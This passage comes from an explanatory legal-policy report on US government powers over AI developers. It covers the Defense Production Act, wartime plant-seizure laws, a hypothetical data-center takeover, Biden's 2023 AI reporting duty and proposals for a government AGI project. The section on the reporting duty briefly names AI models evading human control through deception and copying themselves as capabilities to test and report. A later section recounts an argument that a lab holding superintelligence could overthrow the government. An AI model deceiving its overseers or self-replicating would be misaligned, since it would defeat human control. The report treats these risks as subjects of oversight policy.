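| Allotment | Stay within a maximum quantity for a particular use. | Officials cap the number of chips that may go to a certain kind of work. |

The examples in the last column are hypothetical, and no court has tested them. The directive is the most intrusive because the government could use it to control how a data center runs without removing the owners. Sawyer's order did something similar to the steel companies.

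The regulations are meant to make allocation a last resort. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, Commerce may use these orders only when the supply of a material, service or facility is insufficient. The section on *General procedures* requires the department to draw up a plan first. However, the executive branch wrote these rules and can amend them. The act itself requires only that the president consider the allocation necessary or appropriate.

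### Title III: loans, purchases and subsidies

Title III lets the president support companies financially by guaranteeing loans to them, lending to them directly, buying their products, promising to buy future output, or in some cases subsidizing their costs. The government can also install its own equipment in privately owned factories. One provision covers moving emerging technologies from commercial research into defense use.

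Before signing a purchase contract under Title III, the president normally has to determine in writing that the item is essential to national defense, that industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the contract is the most cost-effective and practical way of getting it. If the total spending to fix one shortfall would exceed $50 million, Congress has to approve it by law. The act can be used without an emergency, but Title III is much easier to use during a declared national emergency because the president can then waive all these requirements.

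Baker suggested using Title III to create an American maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. Only one company, based in the Netherlands, makes these machines. Another suggestion was for the government to guarantee purchases of labeled data for military and intelligence systems.

Much more money has gone into the program since then. The Congressional Research Service counts at least $13.1 billion in appropriations for the act since fiscal year 2020, and the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027 alone. A company that wants some of this money has a reason to cooperate even without a threat to use Title I.

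### Title VII: information, agreements and expiry

Section 705 lets the government demand from any person the information it needs to administer or enforce the act, including information for studies of what American industry can produce. Officials can require reports, issue subpoenas, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony. They must first define the scope and purpose of the inquiry and confirm that no other agency already has adequate data. Refusing carries the same maximum penalty as disobeying a priority order. If a company asks for confidentiality, officials may not publish what it supplied unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. An official who willfully breaks this rule faces the same penalty.

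When President George H. W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he warned that section 705 could intrude inappropriately on business owners and workers in peacetime. The Commerce Department still used the section to survey American AI in 1994. Baker later argued that officials could use it to forecast AI breakthroughs, and that it might be as important for AI as Title I. Two years after Baker made that argument, the Biden administration used the section to require reports from AI developers.

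Section 708 lets companies cooperate in ways that antitrust law might otherwise forbid. The president invites them to make a voluntary agreement that serves national defense, and they can cite the agreement as a defense in any later antitrust suit. The attorney general must first find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) sponsored such an agreement so that companies could coordinate the supply of medical goods.

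Congress has to keep renewing most of the act, and Baker counted 53 renewals by 2021. Some provisions would survive if Congress did not renew it: the protection from liability, the section on voluntary agreements, the ban on wage and price controls without Congress's approval, and the government's power to review foreign takeovers of American companies. Section 705 continues for two years after the act ends. A 1975 law also preserves the president's power to issue priority and allocation orders for energy, so a president could still use such orders to increase oil production after the act's other powers had lapsed.

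### From Korea to COVID-19

During the Korean War, the government used Title I to divide aluminum, copper and other scarce materials between military and civilian producers, as Rozenshtein notes. In 1953 Congress kept the priority and allocation powers for defense production but generally stopped the government from managing the civilian market. The limit requiring two findings dates from that period.

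The act then became a routine part of defense purchasing. Baker reports that the Defense Department puts a DO rating on about 300,000 contracts a year. In 2003 the government gave a DX rating to lightweight GPS receivers for British forces in Iraq. Other agencies have used priority orders for flood defenses around New Orleans, the response to the 2009 flu pandemic, and the FBI's Terrorist Screening Center. Officials also used the energy provisions to direct energy sales during California's power crisis of 2000 and 2001. In *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a report for the Hudson Institute think tank, Nadia Schadlow counts hundreds of different uses, some only loosely connected with defense.

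The COVID-19 pandemic brought the act to public attention. On March 18, 2020, President Trump found that protective equipment and ventilators met the test for controlling a civilian market, and authorized the secretary of health and human services to decide how to distribute them nationwide. Nine days later he authorized Title III spending and waived most of its usual requirements. The administration used these powers sparingly at first, but later in 2020 it used priority orders 18 times to direct raw materials to makers of vaccines and treatments. The Biden administration used priority orders to help Merck manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, after consulting the companies about what they needed.

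Baker found that the executive branch appears not to have used its allocation power since the Korean War, except to designate airliners for military use in a crisis. The pandemic may be another exception. Rozenshtein writes that the Trump and Biden administrations both used compelled contracts and allocation to redirect medical supplies. Baker describes much of the Biden administration's work as "soft" allocation, in which officials steered materials with priority orders and did not have to invoke the allocation power itself. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because Rozenshtein treats compelled contracts and allocation together.

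Baker attributes the disuse to the broad wording, which makes presidents and their advisers hesitate to rely on it. Nobody knows how courts would read the words "manner", "conditions" and "extent", because most of the important cases on the act date from the 1950s. Baker therefore wanted the Justice Department to work out the limits of the power, and Congress to clarify them, before a crisis over electricity, cloud storage or computing capacity.

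A company facing an allocation order could challenge it on several grounds, including free speech and property rights. It could also argue that the power no longer exists because the government has not used it for so long. Trump's March 2020 order would make that argument harder because it expressly delegated the allocation power to a cabinet secretary for use in the pandemic.

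## Other laws that allow a wartime takeover

Congress let the DPA's power to take property lapse in 1953, but it left similar powers in other laws. A wartime president could also use ordinary condemnation law and a patent statute, neither of which requires an emergency. None of these laws mentions AI or data centers.

| Law | What triggers it | What the government gets, and from whom | For how long | Who can end it |
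|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Service Act (50 U.S.C. 3816) | A company refuses or fails to fill a compulsory military order, in war or peace | Possession of that company's plant, mine or other facility | No limit in the text | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| Industrial mobilization law (10 U.S.C. 4882) | A similar refusal, when the country is at war or war is imminent | Possession of a plant that makes military supplies or could readily switch to making them, from its owner or operator | No date for returning the plant | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
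| Communications Act, section 706: radio | The president proclaims a war, a threat of war, a disaster or another national emergency | Use or control of radio stations, from their owners | No limit in the text | The president, or Congress by passing a law |
| Communications Act, section 706: wire | The president proclaims a war or a threat of war | Use or control of wire communication facilities, from their owners | Up to six months after the war or threat ends | The president, or Congress by a resolution that is doubtful since 1983 |
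| IEEPA: control | The president declares an emergency over a foreign threat | Control over property in which a foreign country or national has an interest | Until the emergency ends | The president, or Congress by joint resolution |
| IEEPA: confiscation | As above, plus armed hostilities or a foreign attack | Ownership of property belonging to foreigners who took part | Permanently | The president, who decides what happens to the property |
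| Condemnation | An agency with authority to acquire land goes to court | Land and buildings, from any owner | Permanently or for a fixed term | The agency, or a court if the agency lacks authority |
| Patent and copyright use (28 U.S.C. 1498) | The government or its contractor starts using protected work | Use of patents, copyrights and chip layouts, from any owner | As long as the use continues | The government; the owner can only sue for money |

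### Plants that refuse an order

In 1952, Justice Clark faulted Truman for ignoring the Selective Service Act. Under the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* section, the president can order a company to supply articles or materials that Congress has authorized the government to buy exclusively for the armed forces. The company must give the order whatever priority the president chooses. If the company and the government can't agree on a price, the company must deliver anyway and settle the payment later.

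If the company refuses or fails, the president can take immediate possession of its facility and have any government agency operate it. "Fails" appears to cover a company that tries its best but cannot make the goods to the required quality. The owner receives fair rent. Willful disobedience is a felony punishable by up to three years in prison, compared with one year under the DPA.

In 1973 Congress added a waiting period for orders that would cost more than $25 million. The government must notify the armed services committees of both houses and then wait for 60 days of a congressional session. The 1973 text also lets either house block an order during that time by passing a resolution.

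The second law has no waiting period and no threshold. It is section 4882 of Title 10 (formerly section 2538), among the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provisions. It applies "in time of war or when war is imminent" but does not define "imminent". The head of any department can place the order, decide what price is reasonable and take the plant if the company refuses. Before 1994 only the secretary of defense could do this.

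It is unclear whether "war" in this law includes an undeclared war. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force* lists the law among those that require only a state of war, not a formal declaration. But courts have sometimes read "war" in a statute to mean a declared war.

Under both laws, a company that obeys keeps its plant. Congress wrote both for companies that make physical goods, which makes them difficult to use when the government wants computing.

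### Communications networks

Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president take control of a facility even if its owner hasn't refused a government order. The power over radio is easier to trigger than the power over wire communications. In an early opinion, the Justice Department concluded that the president could take over the country's radio stations, or leave them with their owners and stop them from transmitting messages that would harm national security.

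Congress extended the section to wire facilities in January 1942, seven weeks after Pearl Harbor. The committee report, U.S. Congress' *Powers of President*, described this as substantially the same power the president already had over radio, and cited the wire takeover of the First World War. But the wire power applies in fewer circumstances than the radio power. The text in the U.S. Code allows control of wire facilities only in a war or under threat of one, whereas JURIST's *No Congressional Approval Needed* (2025), a critical commentary, describes section 706 as covering wartime or a national emergency.

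The president decides how much to pay the owners. An owner who thinks the amount is too low receives 75 percent of it and can sue for the rest.

The radio power would be of little use against a data center. It also covers devices that emit radio waves, as AI chips do, but only those that could serve as a navigation aid from more than five miles away. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, ranked the radio power among the "somewhat less promising" options in its *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. The wire power fits better because data centers depend on fiber-optic cables, although Congress was thinking of telephone and telegraph lines.

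### Property with a foreign connection

LawAI rated IEEPA as one of the more promising laws for overseeing AI, and the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also suggested using it in *The White House Chapter*. IEEPA would be much easier to use for regulating AI companies than for taking them over.

Besides freezing assets, the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities* section lets the president "direct and compel" the use of property in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". If a foreign investment fund owned 3 percent of an AI developer, a government lawyer might argue that the fund has an interest in the developer's chips and weights, so the president can direct their use. The developer would answer that its shareholders own shares in the company, not its chips. It could also point out that the Supreme Court refused in 2026 to let the president impose tariffs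 under the same law.

The developer might have a second defense, because IEEPA does not let the president regulate the import or export of "information or informational materials", whatever their format, and a file of weights is arguably information. This exemption does not cover some exports that the government already controlled, but it defines them by reference to provisions that Congress repealed in 2018.

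Congress added the power to confiscate in October 2001. On March 20, 2003, President George W. Bush determined that the United States was in armed hostilities with Iraq and transferred Iraqi government funds, already frozen in American accounts, to the Treasury. An older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act, also gives the president wartime control over property with a foreign interest.

### Land and patents

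In a condemnation case, the owner can dispute the price but usually can't refuse to sell. When the country is at war or war is imminent, one law lets the military take land as soon as it files the case. According to the Congressional Research Service, the permitted purposes are fortifications, coast defenses, training camps, munitions plants, and power for those plants.

Under the U.S. Code's *Patent and copyright cases* section, the government can use a patented invention without permission and without going to court first. A contractor can do the same with the government's consent. The owner can sue for "reasonable and entire compensation" but cannot use this law to make the government stop. The section also covers copyrights and the layouts of semiconductor chips. It does not mention trade secrets or require anyone to hand over files.

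### Switching emergency powers on and off

Truman's 1950 emergency proclamation was still in force in the early 1970s, when a Senate committee began to study what would happen if it ended. The committee discovered that three other emergencies were still in force too. It also found about 470 provisions of law that gave the executive extraordinary powers in an emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service.

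Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. Under the U.S. Code, the president must name the powers that a declaration activates, publish the list, and send it to Congress. The emergency ends if the president ends it, Congress passes a joint resolution to end it, or a year passes without a notice of renewal. Ending it does not undo actions that officials have already completed.

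The act also directs each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether to end the emergency, but Congress has treated this as optional. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) reports that a Senate committee reviewed President Carter's Iran emergency twice in 1979 and 1980. The Service found no public record of another such discussion for about 25 years.

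Congress could originally end an emergency more easily, by passing a concurrent resolution, which needs a majority of both houses but does not go to the president. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a law that let one house of Congress reverse an immigration decision, the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. Congress could therefore no longer use a concurrent resolution to end an emergency, and in 1985 it changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto.

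Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member votes, 34 senators are enough to keep an emergency going. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, concludes in *Congressional Oversight, the Executive, and the Legacy of INS v. Chadha* that without a veto-proof majority only the president can end an emergency. When Congress voted to end Trump's emergency at the southern border, he vetoed the resolution (Brennan Center, 2019). By February 2025, members had submitted 16 resolutions to end emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. One had become law, a resolution signed by President Biden that ended the COVID-19 emergency in 2023.

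Congress never fixed two of the takeover laws in the same way. The Selective Service Act still lets a single house block a large order, and section 706 still lets both houses end control of wire facilities by concurrent resolution. Both vetoes would probably be struck down if challenged. A court would then have to decide whether Congress would have granted the power without the veto. If so, the president could use the power without being subject to the veto. For large Selective Service orders, the notice requirement and the 60-day wait might survive, because *Chadha* was about the veto itself.

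The plant-seizure laws do not depend on a declared emergency. Even if two-thirds of Congress voted to end an emergency, a president who had taken a plant under one of these laws could keep it until Congress passed a law about the seizure itself.

### A data center in a Pacific war

Imagine the United States is fighting a war in the Pacific. Congress has authorized the use of force but has not declared war. An American cloud firm owns a data center with 60,000 AI chips and leases all of it to an American AI developer, which runs its newest model there. The president orders officials to take over the data center so the armed forces can use the chips and the model.

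Condemnation is the best fit for the building. The government could acquire both the cloud firm's ownership and the developer's lease if some law authorized an agency to acquire land for this purpose and Congress had provided the money. The faster wartime procedure probably does not apply, since a data center is not a fort, a training camp or a munitions plant. Condemning the real estate probably would not give the government the chips, because technicians can unplug and remove them.

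The plant-seizure laws would be a better way for the president to get working chips, but officials could use them only after a company refused an order. The cloud firm could accept the order and evict the developer, which would give the armed forces their chips and leave no legal ground for a seizure. If officials sent the order to the developer and the developer refused, the industrial mobilization law would be the safer choice, because it covers a plant's operator as well as its owner. The Selective Service Act allows possession only of a facility "of such person", and the developer, as a tenant, might argue that the building belongs to someone else.

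Both laws also may not cover computing time. The Selective Service Act covers "articles or materials", and the mobilization law covers "products or materials" and manufacturing plants. Computing time looks like a service, and neither law mentions services, although the DPA's allocation power covers them. Government lawyers could reply that the data center produces software and battle plans, and that these are "necessary supplies" for a modern military. They could cite the broad reading of "production" in the Montgomery Ward appeal, though that case arose under a different law.

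The $25 million threshold would also be an obstacle. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, 60,000 chips cost about $2.9 million a day, so a nine-day order would require the 60-day wait. A president in a hurry might place a series of eight-day orders, but a court might treat them as one. The mobilization law avoids this problem if the court accepts that an undeclared war counts or that war is at least "imminent".

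Under section 706, the president could probably take control of the cables that connect the data center to its customers, or close them. Officials could then cut off the developer's customers and reserve the connection for military traffic. They would find it harder to justify running the chips under this section, because computation inside a building is not communication by wire.

IEEPA's confiscation power does not apply, because both companies are American. If an enemy government owned a rack of servers in the same building, the president could confiscate it and give it to the Pentagon. The patent law would let a military contractor use the developer's patented methods, which might help with running the model but would not give anyone access to the building.

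None of these laws clearly covers a model's weights. If officials take possession of the data center, they have the disks that store a copy, but the weights belong to the developer and the laws provide only for operating the plant. Officials could instead order the developer to deliver a copy, arguing that a file on a disk is an "article" or a "product". The developer would answer that it sells access to the model and has never sold the file. The mobilization law covers anything a company is "capable of" producing, so that argument might fail if a court accepts that a file is a product.

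If a court disagreed, the government would have a copy it had no clear right to use. Officials might also be unable to run the model, even with every disk in the building, if the developer had encrypted the weights and kept the keys elsewhere.

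## The AI reporting duty of 2023 to 2025

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.2 used the DPA to require developers of the most powerful models to report to the Commerce Department. This reporting duty was the first power that a president used on AI developers, and one of the mildest available. It lasted less than fifteen months, and no court ruled on it.

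### What companies had to report

The duty applied to companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or showed an intent to develop one. The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers in its weights) that is good at seriously dangerous tasks or could easily be modified to be. Its examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards meant to stop people from using those abilities.

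Commerce had to require reports on four subjects:

- **Training.** What the company was doing or planning, and how it protected the process from sophisticated attackers.
- **Weights.** Who owned and possessed them, and how the company guarded them.
- **Safety tests.** The results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and what the company had done to make the model safer.
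- **Computing clusters.** The existence, location and total computing power of any very large cluster. This part applied to anyone who acquired, built or held one, including a cloud company that trained no models.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, was to write guidance on testing. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run related to biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, influencing real or virtual events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The section did not require models to pass any test, and companies did not need permission to train or release them.

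### Which models and clusters were large enough

Before a model is trained, nobody can be sure what it will be able to do, but its developer can estimate fairly well how much computation the training will take. The order therefore set numerical thresholds for computation, to apply until Commerce wrote its own.

| What | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A model | More than 10^26 operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training |
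| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, from machines in one data center with links faster than 100 gigabits per second |

An operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^12 parameters (a trillion) on 2 x 10^13 words or word pieces. For each word piece, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the training process works out how to adjust it. The total is

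6 x 10^12 x 2 x 10^13 = 1.2 x 10^26 operations.

This model is just over the threshold, so the developer has to report it. With half the data, the total would be 6 x 10^25 operations, below the threshold. The total would also be halved if a multiplication followed by an addition counted as one operation. The order left some room for argument on this point, and Commerce later proposed to count it as two. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each word piece. If this one used a tenth of them, training would take about 1.2 x 10^25 operations, and the developer would not have to report a trillion-parameter model.

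The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one. Training a model with 2 x 10^10 parameters on 10^12 letters of DNA takes about 1.2 x 10^23 operations, which just exceeds the threshold and is within reach of a well-funded university lab.

The number of chips needed to make a cluster reportable depends on the chip and the precision of the arithmetic. Nvidia rates its 2022 H100 chip at about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and its newer B200 at about 2.25 x 10^15. Developers can also do much of training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but roughly double the speed of both chips.

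| Chip | Chips needed, counting 16-bit operations | Chips needed, counting 8-bit operations |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
| B200 | 44,000 | 22,000 |

The order did not specify a precision. Its phrase "theoretical maximum" seems to favor the faster 8-bit format, and so the smaller chip counts. The 60,000-chip data center in the example of a Pacific war would be reportable with B200s at either precision, but with H100s only at 8-bit.

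A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at full theoretical speed, could train the trillion-parameter model in 1.2 x 10^6 seconds, or 14 days. Real training might reach 40 percent of that speed and take about five weeks. A cluster half as large could train the model in ten weeks. No one would have to report that cluster, but the developer would still have to report the model.

Commerce estimated in September 2024 that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that the lowest threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use". The duty to report plans therefore mattered more than the duty to report finished models. Faster chips would gradually have brought in more companies, and the order required Commerce to keep the thresholds up to date. *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation,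 a think tank, objected to the use of computing thresholds. The amount of computing is an imperfect guide to danger, since a developer with better methods can get the same abilities from less of it.

### From a survey to a proposed rule

The order gave Commerce 90 days. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) announced that the government had used the DPA "to compel" reports. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the tests behind those reports did not yet have a common standard.

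For months the public learned little else. When LawAI reviewed the government's powers over AI in July 2024, it had to rely partly on Commerce's social media posts to establish that the reporting had begun. Commerce did not describe the survey until September, when it proposed making reporting permanent. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024), inferred that this survey was the one the White House had announced in January. Commerce's accounts differ slightly in tone. The proposal calls the survey mandatory, while the press release, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), calls it a "pilot survey".

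Commerce's proposed rule would have required a company to send a short notice each quarter if it planned to exceed the threshold for a model or a cluster within six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, giving the company 30 days to answer and 14 days to fix any incomplete answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would still have had to confirm, seven quarters in a row, that it had nothing to report.

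A developer planning to start training a trillion-parameter model on September 1 would have to mention it in the notice due on April 15, which covers plans up to October 15. If the bureau sent its questions on May 1, the answers would be due by May 31. Officials would then know about the model and the security around it three months before training began.

The proposal also departed from the order in several ways:

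- It raised the networking speed in the definition of a cluster to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data center. A developer could no longer avoid reporting simply by spreading a fast-linked cluster over two sites.
- It moved biological models to a separate survey.
- It counted the operations in a "training run", whereas the order counted everything used to train a model. If a developer used 8 x 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 x 10^25 for later refinement, the order clearly applied. The rule might not have, depending on whether the two stages were one run.
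- It let the bureau ask for "other information" about safety, reliability or national security risks. Commerce presented this as something the order required, but the order's list has no such item.

Commerce expected the new respondents to spend about 5,000 hours a year in total on the reports. It invited comments until October 11, 2024. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, wanted Commerce to add a confidential channel for employees to report dangers and a registry of large collections of advanced chips. Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a libertarian-leaning group, asked Commerce to withdraw the rule, partly because indefinite reporting would put companies' proprietary information at risk.

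Commerce had not finished the rule by mid-November, according to *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that President Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule or formally withdrawn the proposal. The quarterly duty never took effect because the revocation removed the instruction behind the proposal.

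### A supply law or a safety law?

Both sides accepted that section 705 of the DPA lets the government demand information for studies of what American industry can supply for national defense. They disagreed about whether AI safety test results are that kind of information.

In its proposed rule, Commerce noted that makers of aircraft, missile launchers, satellites and cybersecurity software already use AI, and predicted that they will need the most capable models to stay competitive. It argued that the government therefore needs to know how many American companies can build such models and whether to support more of them. It said the government also needs to know whether the models are reliable, since an unpredictable model is of little use in a weapon, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. Commerce added that the defense industry has to prepare for adversaries who use similar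 models to develop weapons.

This reasoning works well for reliability and cybersecurity. An army buying shells wants to know whether they will explode in the barrel, which is a question about supply as well as safety. The reasoning is less convincing for a test of whether a chatbot could help an amateur make a pathogen, because the result is more about a threat than a product. Commerce could still point out that the act's definition of national defense includes homeland security.

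The administration sometimes described the duty in terms of safety rather than supply. Boak quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that standard. That sounds like a regulator's aim, although section 4.2 set no safety standard for companies to meet.

At a hearing in June 2024, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, pressed Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo on the use of the Defense Production Act (DPA) to require AI reporting. Obernolte said that the act was meant for securing munitions in wartime, that the country was not at war, and that the companies concerned had nothing to do with the defense supply chain. Raimondo replied that modern defense depends on AI, chips, data centers and drones as well as tanks and missiles. The exchange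 appears in *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024), published by Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which objects in its commentary that AI was not in short supply and that the reporting did nothing to increase production.

The wartime objection is weak because the DPA also applies in peacetime, and LawAI called public objections of this kind "legally dubious". (A separate plan in the order, to make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models, did rely on IEEPA and an emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015.) The absence of a shortage is not decisive either, because one purpose of studying an industry is to find out whether a shortage is coming. The Bureau of Industry and Security has also used section 705 for a mandatory survey about drug ingredients.

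LawAI was more troubled by the open-ended reporting, which it thought raised real concerns about executive overreach. Earlier surveys under section 705 described an industry at one moment, but the order required companies to report "on an ongoing basis", in peacetime and with no end date.

*Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a paper for the free-market Mercatus Center, made the fullest case against the duty. Section 705 lets the government demand information to administer or enforce the act. Mehra argues that because the act exists to secure goods and services for defense, the section does not cover information that officials want for other purposes. In Mehra's view, the reports would mainly have helped the government design future AI regulation.

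Mehra's criticism fits the order as a whole better than it fits the reporting duty. The passages Mehra quotes as evidence, on discrimination, job losses and the labeling of AI-generated content, come from the order's opening statements of purpose and principle. Section 4.2 refers to national defense and critical infrastructure, and the reports it required had nothing to do with labeling or jobs.

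Mehra also thinks that courts might have applied the major questions doctrine, which makes them reluctant to read vague statutory language as granting powers of vast economic or political significance. The case for economic significance looks weak. Even at $500 an hour, Commerce's estimate of 5,000 hours a year would cost the industry $2.5 million annually. Mehra worries more about delays to new products, but section 4.2 did not require companies to delay them. The case for political significance is stronger, because legislators were actively debating how to regulate AI. Mehra counts 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024.

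Mehra's paper nonetheless suggests that a president could lawfully require developers to disclose security vulnerabilities under the act, provided the order identified a specific threat, such as cyberattacks by a foreign adversary, and tied each demand to a concrete defense need. Much of what Biden's order required about the security of model weights might meet those conditions.

None of these arguments reached a judge. Americans for Prosperity Foundation filed one lawsuit over the order, on the same day as Commerce's survey, but sought only records about why the administration had invoked the DPA. The group announced the suit in Americans for Prosperity's *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden's AI Overreach* (2024). The companies that had to report had the clearest grounds to sue, but they had little reason to fight the government over a few hundred hours of paperwork.

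### What the reports yielded

The government has published almost nothing about what companies reported. The main official account is a sentence in the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It says that companies had told the department about their red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It names no company and gives no test result or number of clusters.

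Section 705's confidentiality rule explains some of this secrecy, but Commerce could have released totals or general findings. Without them, outsiders cannot tell whether the reports revealed a danger officials did not already know of, or changed any decision. They also cannot tell how much information arrived after the first survey, since the quarterly system never started.

The DPA gave officials the companies' own accounts of their tests, but not access to the models. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a body within Commerce, began testing major new models before release under voluntary agreements with two leading developers.

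### How far the act reaches

The episode established a practice but not a legal rule, because no judge decided whether the duty was lawful. Two consecutive presidents disagreed about whether it was wise. Members of Congress also objected to it within months, so it would be a poor example of the long, unquestioned practice that Justice Frankfurter thought could help define a president's power.

Rozenshtein thinks that Biden's use of the Defense Production Act makes it harder for a developer to claim that the act does not apply to AI at all. But that does not make every demand under the act lawful. The reporting duty, which even so Republicans had called overreach, relied on the power to demand information. That power is much weaker than the Title I power to compel performance, which the Pentagon threatened to use in 2026.

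Another limit concerns access to the model itself. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, describe the part of the act that contains section 705 as a "potpourri" of provisions that mostly help the government administer the rest. They argue that it allows officials to look for weak points in supply chains, but not to make a developer hand over a model for vetting. They overstate Biden's order when they say it required model testing, because the order required developers only to report results. The correction strengthens their argument, since the precedent covers only reports. The access arrangements the Trump administration introduced in 2026 are voluntary.

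A president who wanted the reports again might not need a new law or even a new order on AI. Commerce's authority to run surveys under section 705 came from Executive Order 13603, a general 2012 order that delegates DPA powers to departments. Trump's revocation ended the instruction to collect reports from AI developers but left that delegation in place.

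## Plans and scenarios for a government takeover, 2024 to 2025

While the Commerce Department was collecting its first reports from AI developers in 2024, a few writers began to discuss a much larger intervention, in which the government would take charge of building the most advanced AI. At first the idea circulated mainly among AI safety researchers, in classified policy discussions and in speculative scenarios. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic brought it to a wider public in early 2026, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

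Two terms recur in this writing. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, and superintelligence means AI much smarter than people.

### Aschenbrenner's merged lab

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *The Project*, part of the essay series Situational Awareness. He predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

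He expected officials to act once leading scientists agreed that AGI was close, much as the Manhattan Project began only after most physicists accepted that an atomic bomb was possible. He thought they might act sooner after a frightening demonstration, such as a model helping novices make bioweapons or hacking critical systems on its own, or after discovering that Chinese spies had infiltrated the labs. He also expected the government to be late and clumsy. In his account, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for his first funding for research toward the bomb, and then got only $6,000.

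Aschenbrenner thought the government would probably work through contracts. The labs would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), perhaps in a joint venture with the cloud companies and the government, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would end up controlling this team, its computing cluster and all military uses of the resulting AI. Once the initial danger had passed, companies could develop civilian products, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner.

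One of his reasons was that the chief executive of a private lab with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, even without the staff's help, because AI would be doing most of their work. He argued that courts, laws and generals who refuse illegal orders have restrained the government for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI labs "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also doubted that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign, or that competing startups would slow down when safety required it.

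The essay is vague about what would happen if a lab refused to merge. Aschenbrenner said only that if a lab built superintelligence tomorrow, "of course the Feds would step in". He was more confident that the project would happen than that it would be run well, and suggested that the Senate confirm its key officials.

One of the triggers he described occurred roughly when he predicted. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public over safety concerns. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed the White House's new interest in controlling powerful models partly to the models' ability to find security flaws. By December 2026 the leading labs had not been merged and were still competing, but his forecast runs until 2028.

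### A Manhattan Project by contract

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000, reports each year on how economic relations with China affect national security. In November 2024, all twelve commissioners approved the commission's *2024 Report to Congress*. The first of the report's 32 recommendations was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

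Despite the name, the commission did not propose that the government own or run anything. (The Army directed the original Manhattan Project, and the government owned its main plants.) It asked Congress for two specific things:

- Authority and money for the executive branch to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.
- An instruction to the secretary of defense to give a DX rating, the highest priority rating under the DPA, to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem".

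The government would therefore control who gets supplies first and gain influence as a large customer. The DX rating would put AI ahead of nearly every other defense purchase, but would not determine which lab gets the next shipment of chips if all of them hold DX orders.

The commission wanted Congress to start the program at once and named no event that should trigger it. It argued that whichever country leads in technologies with a first-mover advantage will tip the balance of power. However, its key findings offer only modest support for a crash program. The commission found the United States ahead in AI models, total computing power and advanced chips. It described heavy Chinese investment and military uses of AI, but no Chinese equivalent of the Manhattan Project.

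### Pooling the chips in AI 2027

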